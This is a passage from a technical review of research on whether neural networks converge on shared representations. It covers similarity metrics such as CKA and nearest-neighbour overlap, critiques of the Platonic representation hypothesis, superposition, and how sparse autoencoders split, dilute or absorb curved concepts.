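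The table gives results for translating from one text encoder into two others, GTR and GTE. "Right text first" is how often the translated vector was closer to the target encoder's vector for the same text than to its vector for any other text in the test. A perfect translation would have an average rank of 1. The matching baseline uses optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points with the least total mismatch.

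| Target and method | Cosine with the right vector | Right text first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| GTR, matching baseline | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| GTE, vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% | 1.18 |
| GTE, matching baseline | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |

The two GTE rows have almost the same cosine, but one method nearly always finds the right text and the other never does. A cosine of 0.85 is evidently weak evidence of a match in this space, because thousands of wrong vectors are even closer.

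Such translation works only if the arrangement is irregular. Twelve months spaced evenly around a circle would fit onto another such circle in 24 ways, counting rotations and reflections, and the shape alone wouldn't show which point was January. Vec2vec's success is therefore good evidence that text encoders share a lot of detailed structure. It doesn't directly test the more surprising half of the Platonic hypothesis, because all three encoders process text.

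### Correcting the scores for model size

Bigger models can also look more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such effects, one from the width of the vectors and the other from the number of layers.

If two models' representations of $n$ inputs are independent random noise with $d$ dimensions, their CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. It isn't zero because the inner products between unrelated columns of numbers are rarely exactly zero, and a wide model has many columns. With 1,024 inputs, noise with 200 dimensions scores about 0.16, and noise with 4,096 dimensions scores 0.80. The effect is smaller for real representations, which concentrate their variance in fewer directions, but it still grows with width. By contrast, the expected overlap of $k$ nearest neighbours is only $k/(n-1)$,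 which doesn't depend on width.

The number of layers affects the score because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the deeper models will tend to get a higher top score by chance alone.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions among the pictures, repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. They take the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed as the new zero:

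$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same number of Wikipedia pictures as Huh and colleagues. After the correction, CKA's correlation with the ranking of the language models by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that measures distances between nearby inputs showed no alignment after correction, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods. They found little evidence of a shared global arrangement, but their results do not refute the Platonic hypothesis, which also implies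 shared neighbourhoods.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a stricter comparison. When the measure also required the similarity values to match within a small tolerance, agreement fell and the advantage of larger vision models shrank, both for neighbours and for the global arrangement.

### What counts as a neighbour

Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may include anything with wheels, since there may be nothing closer. Among millions, a vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds captions that name the same make of car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two models' neighbours still overlap in a larger collection. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures as queries and enlarged the collection that DINOv2,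 a vision model, and OpenLlama, a language model, searched for neighbours.

| Size of the collection | Overlap for k = 1 | Overlap for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times what would be expected by chance in a collection this large. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, and that most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates their filter had missed. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models or two sizes of OpenLlama, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure alone does not explain the loss.

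When $k$ was always set to 1% of the collection, the overlap between text and images stayed stable as the collection grew. In a collection of 1 million, the trend for better language models to align more with vision vanished with $k = 10$ and returned with $k$ at 1%. Ten neighbours are also about 1% of the small collection, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is agreement about broad categories.

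Their evidence about where text and images disagree is mixed. On ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into classes, they used the agreement between vision models as a ceiling for text–image agreement. Text and images reached 83–92% of that ceiling by CKA but only 51–58% by RSA, which fits the view that they share only the strongest directions. Yet when the researchers computed RSA separately within each class, the figure was 77–85%. If fine detail were the main problem, we would expect the figure to be lower within classes than across all the pictures. Longer captions raised the agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing information in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap.

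Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. Scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer predicted alignment for recent models as they had for older ones. The old trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace part of this levelling-off to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often say little about what a picture shows. They measured how much each of 21 language models overlapped with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and correlated that overlap with the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the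 captions' content seems to matter more than their length. The correlation was 0.73 for a test of science questions, but it was not significant for mathematical word problems, which depend less on knowing what things look like.

Herbst and colleagues also give comparisons that help interpret the scores. With good captions, separately trained vision and language models reached an overlap of more than 0.3. This is higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained together to match pictures with captions, although a newer model of that type scored higher than both. Two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. The scores show that the trend continues for newer models, but they all come from samples of 1,024 pictures, so they don't answer the objection about larger collections.

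*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes such conflicts to the use of different criteria. It arranges the criteria in a hierarchy and describes what two models share by which ones they pass. By that standard, the re-tests agree more than one would expect from their titles. Vision and language models group items similarly when each item's neighbors are taken to be the nearest 1%, and better models do so more when the captions are informative. Agreement is weak on exact distances and on the closest few items among millions. Whether to call this convergence depends on whether one expects the remaining gap to close, and no one has yet shown that it is closing.

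### Equal predictions from different representations

One might hope that models which make the same predictions must at least have similar representations. For exactly equal predictions, this is true of the final layer up to an invertible linear transformation, provided that the context vectors and output vectors span the whole space. The shuffled and lengthened output vectors of Nielsen and colleagues, described earlier, are a counterexample for nearly equal predictions, if "nearly" refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

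$$D(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

The KL divergence weights each term by $p(y)$, so unlikely answers hardly count. Suppose two models both give a picture a 99.8% probability of showing a cat. One gives 0.19% to "dog" and 0.01% to "truck", and the other gives the reverse. The KL divergence is only 0.005, although "dog" is 19 times as likely as "truck" in the first model and one-nineteenth as likely in the second. The dog vector in one model could easily be where the truck vector is in the other, and vice versa.

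The counterexample uses this weakness. Nielsen and colleagues simulated it, increasing the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a correlation that equals 1 when representations are linearly related never rose above about 0.001.

Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10 photographs. In one run, the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, far from zero, so they matched in performance more than in predictions.

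To get a guarantee, they replace the KL divergence with a distance that gives unlikely answers full weight. Choose a reference answer $y_0$, and let $\psi_p(y)$ be the standard deviation, over all inputs, of $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x)$. The main part of the distance is the largest value, over the answers $y$, of

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi_p(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi_{p'}(y)}\right]}$$

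It also includes the same quantity for the reference answer, a matching part with inputs and answers swapped, and two small terms that make it a proper distance. In the simulation, the distance stayed at about 1.32 no matter how long the output vectors became.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most $\epsilon$, then the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. Their measure of dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00017 for the 2,880 dimensions of gpt-oss-120b. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to be informative. The theorem shows that a guarantee is possible, but researchers can't yet use it to certify that two real language models have similar representations.

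In practice, wider networks seem to be more alike. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, on a simple task of classifying points in a plane. Wider networks had more similar predictions by the new distance, more similar representations, and less variation from run to run. This fits the claim that larger models converge, although these networks are tiny and all learned the same task from the same kind of data.

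### Easy properties take up most of the variance

A high similarity score can also hide a difference in what two models compute. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments that Lampinen and colleagues published in 2024. A small network learned to compute two properties of a list of binary inputs. One was easy, because a weighted sum of the inputs determines it, and the other required a highly nonlinear calculation. The network got both right on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

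A toy version shows what this does to similarity scores. Let $e$ and $h$ be an easy and a hard property with values of +1 or −1, each equally common and independent of the other. A model represents an input by the vector $(3e, h)$. The variance is 9 along the first direction and 1 along the second, so the easy property carries 90% of it. The sign of each coordinate still gives both properties without error. If $g$ is a different hard property, also independent, the CKA between this model and some others is:

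| Other model | Properties in common | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| e only | Easy | 0.99 |
| h only | Hard | 0.11 |
| (3e, g) | Easy | 0.99 |
| (e, 3h) | Easy and hard | 0.22 |

The model that computes the same two properties scores 0.22, while a model that computes a different hard property scores 0.99. Lampinen and colleagues report comparable results for RSA in trained networks. A network that computed both properties looked very much like one that computed only the easy property. Networks trained only on hard tasks sometimes looked more like networks trained on easier tasks than like others trained on the same tasks.

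The imbalance arises partly because networks tend to learn easy properties first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the variance. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another reason is that a nonlinear property can have several representations that aren't linear transformations of one another. For "exactly one of the two inputs is 1", a network can draw its internal boundaries in different ways, each of which discards different information. This spreads the property over more directions and makes separately trained networks less alike. Similar biases appeared in the 2024 experiments with transformers and convolutional networks, and also for properties that were merely more common in the data.

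A different similarity measure would not necessarily help. One that ignored variance would give directions that contain only noise as much weight as any others. Interventions are better evidence, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose what to intervene on, so they may never test the hard property.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

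Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A much simpler scheme encrypts each digit by adding a secret digit and keeping only the last digit of the result. With the secret digits 9 and 8, the numbers 3 and 4 both become 2. Given only the encrypted digits, a computer adds them and gets 4. Subtracting both secret digits gives −13, whose remainder after division by 10 is 7, the correct sum of 3 and 4. Real schemes can carry out any combination of additions and multiplications on encrypted data. The representations contain the numbers and the computer calculates with them correctly, but a probe or similarity score would reveal nothing useful.

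Computing on encrypted data proves that a system can compute with a property without representing it in any form that present methods would recognise. No one suggests that neural networks encrypt their representations. Such computation is too slow for many purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues think that similar practical limits may push networks towards simpler formats.

Lampinen and colleagues still consider representation analysis useful. The easy properties it finds do affect the output, and two networks that look alike because they share an easy property do share part of their computation. But they doubt that the method alone can give a complete account. They recommend first describing everything a system does, then checking which of those behaviours the known representations explain. In their small network, this check would quickly show that the prominent direction has no effect on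 half of the answers.

They also offer two explanations for the convergence that Huh and colleagues describe. Models may mostly agree on the easiest properties, which dominate the variance in all of them, or there may be real limits on which representations a learning system can arrive at. One result from Koepke and colleagues fits the first explanation. On ImageNet, the RSA between text and images was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three strongest components of each model, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Each model ordered the pictures consistently along the weaker components, so these were not just noise, but the vision and language models ordered the pictures differently.

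## Sparse autoencoders applied to curved concepts

Similarity scores mostly reflect the few directions with the most variance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also find rare concepts that account for little variance, because it has a dictionary of thousands of atoms and uses only a few of them to describe each input. But each atom is a single direction, while months, years and character counts lie on curves. An SAE can reconstruct such a curve accurately and still split it among so many atoms that inspecting them one at a time would not reveal the curve.

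### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 2,048 dimensions can hold only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies how a network can fit them in by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose a model represents five concepts in two dimensions, using unit vectors 72 degrees apart. Call the concepts A to E in order around the circle. If only A is present, its vector has an inner product of 1 with itself, 0.31 with its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 with C and D. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero leaves only A. But if A and C are both present, the sum of their vectors has an inner product of 0.19 with each of them and 0.62 with B. The same calculation then detects B, which is absent, and misses A and C. Superposition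 therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

Superposition also explains why single neurons are hard to interpret, because each one can respond to many unrelated concepts. SAEs are an attempt to undo superposition. If each input involves only a few concepts, the sparsest description of many inputs may reveal the concepts' directions, even when there are more directions than dimensions.

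### Concepts that occur together

In the five-concept example, overlap is a nuisance that the model has to filter out. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto et al.) shows that overlap can be useful when concepts tend to occur together. If two words always appear together, a model can represent each of them by $1/\sqrt{2}$ in a single dimension. Each word then contributes 0.5 to its own reconstruction and 0.5 to the other's, so both come out as 1. But if one word appears alone, both come out as 0.5.

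Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia, and then to rebuild the lists. The rebuilt value for word $i$ is

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is its vector, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum is the interference from other words. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get dimensions nearly to themselves, and the network could hardly rebuild them when they appeared alone. In real passages it rebuilt them with an R² above 0.5. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the result.

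Sharing dimensions in this way also takes smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires a vector of length about 1 for each concept, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of concepts. If the concepts share dimensions, they add up to only the number of dimensions. A training penalty on large weights should therefore favour sharing, and clusters of related words did reappear in a larger network when the researchers added one.

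An earlier result in *Toy Models of Superposition* is consistent with this. A network with room for only one of two correlated concepts represents their sum and drops their difference. As concepts become less sparse, the network's solution approaches the principal components.

Some maps and circles form without any correlations in the data, so they need a different explanation. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, with each pair of cities appearing only once. The city vectors still contained a map, because the network needed coordinates to do the task. Keeping only the vector directions that encoded the map left accuracy at 93%, compared with 98% for the full network, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

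### One circle, many dictionaries

If the twelve months lie on a circle of radius 1, an SAE can reconstruct any point on that circle exactly with four atoms, which point right, left, up and down. Opposite directions need separate atoms because activations can't be negative. A month at 30 degrees is 0.87 of the "right" atom plus 0.5 of the "up" atom, and no point on the circle needs more than two atoms.

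The SAE could instead have twelve atoms, one for each month. Each month then needs only its own atom, and a point halfway between two adjacent months is 0.52 times the sum of their atoms. This reconstruction is also exact, but someone inspecting the two dictionaries would report two pairs of opposite seasonal directions in the first and twelve separate months in the second.

The penalty in the training objective differs between the dictionaries. With $N$ evenly spaced atoms, the total activation reaches its maximum of $1/\cos(\pi/N)$ halfway between two adjacent atoms.

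| Atoms | Most atoms active at once | Largest total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.414 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.035 |
| 365 | 2 | 1.00004 |

The penalty therefore favours more atoms, although the gain soon becomes tiny. It does so regardless of how a model uses the circle. In Llama, where the circle of weekdays behaves much like seven separate labels, one atom per day may be a good description. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads rotate the whole curve that represents the character count, and using a separate atom for each stretch of the curve would hide that rotation.

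### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a general account of this choice. They replace the sum of directions in the linear representation hypothesis with a sum of points on curves or surfaces:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input, $m_i$ is the input's position on the manifold for concept $i$, and $f_i$ places that manifold in the model's representation space. The representation of a sentence about a hot day in July might combine a point on the month circle with a point on a curve for temperature. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a model to reason with and don't claim that real networks follow it.

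In their terms, an SAE captures a manifold if one small group of atoms can rebuild every point on it. The group can have no more atoms than the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions, so at most two for a circle and three for a helix. Their theorem guarantees capture of a manifold in a $k$-dimensional flat space if some group of $k$ atoms spans exactly that space, the reconstruction error is small, and the absolute cosine between any two atoms in the SAE is below $1/(2k-1)$. That limit is 0.33 for a circle but only 0.09 for a curve in six dimensions, such as Haiku's character count.

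The theorem assumes an idealised way of computing activations that allows negative values. An ordinary SAE has no negative activations, so two atoms aren't enough to represent a circle centred on the origin. The four-atom dictionary above solves this with pairs of opposite atoms, but each pair has a cosine of −1, which breaks the third condition. The theorem is therefore a weak guide to what trained SAEs will do with circles.

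An SAE that doesn't capture a manifold may tile it, with different atoms covering different regions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, each region has its own atom and the atoms are rarely active together, as in the twelve-month dictionary. In dilution, several atoms are active at every point and nearby points share some of them, but no small group covers the whole curve. For example, sixty atoms might be spread around the month circle, with six active at each point.

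### Known curves and Llama's curves

To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built data from 48 known shapes in a 128-dimensional space. The shapes were circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments, with six versions of each. Each data point was the sum of points on four of the 48 shapes. The researchers trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations, with 512 atoms and values of $k$ from 3 to 25. They then measured how well a few atoms could rebuild each shape.

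The SAEs captured the shapes best near $k = 4$. Smaller $k$ shattered the shapes among unrelated atoms, and larger $k$ diluted them. This peak is puzzling, because four shapes need about ten coordinates on average, and four active atoms provide only one per shape. The benchmark is also an easy test of superposition. The shapes need 126 dimensions in total, counting one for each line segment, and 128 are available, although the shapes' randomly chosen subspaces still overlap.

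Bhalla and colleagues then turned to layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, where they had found curves or surfaces for concepts such as temperature, age, color and years. They trained five types of SAE, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, on 500 million tokens. None captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more atoms, well past the number of dimensions that each manifold occupies. For the concept of years, most SAEs had some atoms that were active for years ten apart, which track the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. The researchers classify this as dilution.

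They also found that moving a representation in small steps from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's answers gradually, and they take this as evidence that the model uses the curves. The result shows that the direction between the two days matters, but it is weak evidence that the points in between have meanings of their own, because almost any small step changes a model's probabilities gradually. Gupta and colleagues' experiments on the same model suggest that, for weekdays, these points mostly don't have their own meanings.

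### Grouping atoms by when they are active

If an SAE has spread a curve over many atoms, researchers can try to reassemble it. The obvious method is to group atoms that point in similar directions, but this can fail because atoms from the same curve can be at right angles. Examples are the "right" and "up" atoms in the four-atom dictionary and the January and April atoms in the twelve-month one.

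Bhalla and colleagues instead group atoms by when they are active. Let $s_i$ be 1 if atom $i$ is active on an input and −1 if it isn't. They fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two atoms depend on each other once the model has accounted for all the others. If a third atom explains why two atoms tend to be active together, their coupling is zero even though they are correlated. Atoms that capture a curve together should have positive couplings, while atoms that shatter it should have negative ones, since an active January atom makes an active July atom less likely. Dilution should give a mixture of positive and negative couplings. A strong coupling of either sign is therefore a reason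 to put two atoms in the same group.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine atoms, three each for colors, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active when another is, separated the three concepts most clearly, while the cosine between atoms did not. This test was small, and its atoms were chosen with knowledge of the concepts, but the method also recovered temperature, color and political bias from a full SAE without being given those concepts in advance. It found one unexpected group, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The researchers still call the approach a workaround, because many atoms respond to several concepts and blur the groups.

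The harm an overlap does also depends on how often the two atoms are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that two atoms that are never active together don't interfere, whatever their cosine. For atoms of length one that are either on or off, its measure of interference is the cosine times the probability that both are on. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.5 that are active together on one input in a thousand score 0.0005, while two with a cosine of 0.05 that are active together on half of all inputs score 0.025, fifty times as much.

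### Fitting a curve to a known concept

Researchers who already know which concept they want can skip the dictionary. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, describes a probe that finds the curve directly. An ordinary probe for release dates predicts the year itself. This one also learns which functions of the year are easiest to predict. It looks for a smooth function $f$ of the concept's value $z$, together with weights $w$ and an offset $b$, that minimise

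$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(z) - w^\top x - b)^2\big]$$

The function must have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise $f = 0$ would be a perfect solution. The method then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. For twelve evenly spaced months on a circle, the first two would be a cosine and a sine. In a second stage, the method regresses the representations on each function $f_k$ to find the direction $u_k$ in which the model encodes it. The estimated curve is $u_1f_1(z) + u_2f_2(z) + \dots$

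Modell applied this to layer 16 of Llama-2 7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The first function was almost the release date itself. The first five together could roughly separate the decades, and a similar analysis of 17,381 places in the US separated many of the states.

To test whether the model uses the curve, he added points from the curve to the representations of 1,400 titles and measured how often the model then gave a release year within two years of the target. The intervention had some success, especially around layers 8 and 14, but had no effect from layer 20 onwards. This test is much broader than Gurnee and Tegmark's three examples, but he compared the results only with the unaltered model, so it doesn't show that following the curve works better than moving along a straight line.

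The probe needs labelled examples, perhaps tens of thousands for a large model. It also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the input. Release dates probably violate this assumption, since styles of music and film change over time. The timeline found by the probe could then include a direction that actually represents a style.

### Splitting and absorption

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved concepts explain several known problems with SAEs. The trouble with steering by single atoms is plausibly one of them. For example, adding one unit of the July atom to a representation of January gives the centre of the circle of months, which represents no month.

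Curves can also cause a problem called feature splitting. An atom in a small dictionary is often replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and the table for the month circle shows why the training penalty would reward this. But splitting doesn't require a curve. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on the task of naming a word's first letter, and found that one SAE had separate atoms for words starting with a capital "L" and a small "l". They consider such splits fairly harmless because people can still recognise the parts.

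Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE with about 16,000 atoms, Chanin and colleagues found one that seemed to detect words starting with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). It did not activate on the word "short", but another atom, specific to "short", did. This second atom pointed only slightly in the "starts with s" direction (cosine 0.12), but it activated about five times as strongly as the main atom usually does, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching off the "short" atom greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with s" part from this atom, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

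The general atom has a gap because training rewards using few atoms. Suppose "starts with s" and "short" are unit vectors at right angles, and the word "short" is represented by their sum. With one atom for each vector, reconstructing the word takes two active atoms with a total activation of 2. If the second atom instead points halfway between the vectors, it can reconstruct the word alone, with an activation of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with s" atom is inactive on the word "short".

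Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial concepts, each a straight direction at right angles to the others in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it merged those two as in the example. Curvature can't explain the merging, since the directions were straight. It happens because one concept implies another, as "owl" implies "bird". The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma, and it was more common in SAEs with more atoms and in those with fewer atoms active at once.

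### Different seeds, different atoms

An SAE starts training from random weights, and a different random seed can lead to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. Each atom has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a dictionary vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. For each kind of vector, the researchers paired the atoms of the two SAEs one-to-one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

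The two SAEs shared 42% of their atoms when each had 32,768 atoms and was trained on a small model, Pythia-160M. They shared 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 atoms each. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Not all the unshared atoms were noise. For example, one responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was clear and accurate.

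Many dictionaries can represent a curve equally well, so Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds may simply divide the same curves differently. The cosine threshold limits how much of the mismatch between seeds this can explain. If two SAEs each use four evenly spaced atoms for a circle, every atom in one is within 45 degrees of an atom in the other, so their cosine is at least 0.71 and they still count as shared. In three dimensions, though, two sets of axes can be oriented so that no atom in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any atom in the other, which is too low to count as shared. Two SAEs may also use different numbers of atoms for the same curve, which leaves some atoms unmatched.

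Curves could therefore produce unshared atoms, but none of these studies measured what fraction of unshared atoms come from curves. The Supreme Court atom doesn't look like part of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of SAE, not different seeds. They found little agreement between individual atoms but strong agreement in how the SAEs arranged the points of a given curve. Some of that second agreement is expected because all these SAEs reconstruct the same points fairly well.

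Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training objective, which has many solutions that no small change can improve. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because longer training increases absorption but also increased agreement between seeds. SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of penalty-trained SAEs for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of atoms in common. The month circle suggests a possible reason. Total activation is lowest when every month has its own atom, whereas the objective of a TopK SAE that allows two active atoms does not favor that dictionary over the four-atom one.

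### Atoms inside atoms, and what is left over

Even an atom that recurs may not be a basic unit. Paulo and Belrose cite work by Leask and colleagues, who showed that a second SAE can decompose the atoms of the first. Chanin and colleagues describe an atom for "Einstein" that breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The month atoms can also be decomposed, since each is a sum of at most two atoms from the four-atom dictionary. But Einstein isn't a point on any obvious curve, so an atom can be divisible just because it combines ordinary straight concepts.

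SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of every representation, and some researchers call the missing part dark matter. Bhalla and colleagues list 25 SAEs for Llama, and all but one left 11% to 16% of the variance unexplained. Doubling the number of atoms changed the unexplained share by at most 1.3 percentage points in the eight pairs of TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in size. The larger SAEs may have needed more training data, so the comparison doesn't show that size never helps.

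Curvature can contribute to this error if only a few atoms can be active at once. Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle, like the one for months, and only one atom can be active for that circle. Twelve atoms then leave an average of 2.3% of the squared length unexplained, and four atoms leave 18%. With two atoms active, the error is zero in both cases. It is unclear whether real SAEs have too few active atoms in this way. Chanin and colleagues also cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that not all of the error is linearly decomposable, which is consistent with some of the error coming from curved structure but doesn't establish it.

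### Using SAEs despite these problems

The strongest argument for SAEs is that they can find things nobody thought to look for. For example, Gurnee and colleagues started their work on line breaks from ten crosscoder atoms, even though each atom covered only part of the range of character counts. Bhalla and colleagues mention other successes, including an OpenAI tool for debugging models, a detector of personal data in use at the Japanese company Rakuten, and a search for possible signs of Alzheimer's disease in a biological model. The last two come from Goodfire, an interpretability company that also took part in Bhalla and colleagues' study.

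Critics have found that simple baselines steer models better than SAEs do, and that SAEs add little to ordinary probes. These findings are compatible with SAEs' successes, because steering and probing usually start from a concept researchers can already name. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's dictionary as one useful way to divide up a representation, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

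Researchers searching for ideas can tolerate missing atoms, especially if they check what they find with interventions. Monitoring a model for deception or bias is more demanding. Chanin and colleagues warn that an atom that seems to track such behaviour may not activate in some cases because a narrower atom has absorbed them, and that looking at the inputs that activate the atom most would not reveal the missed cases.
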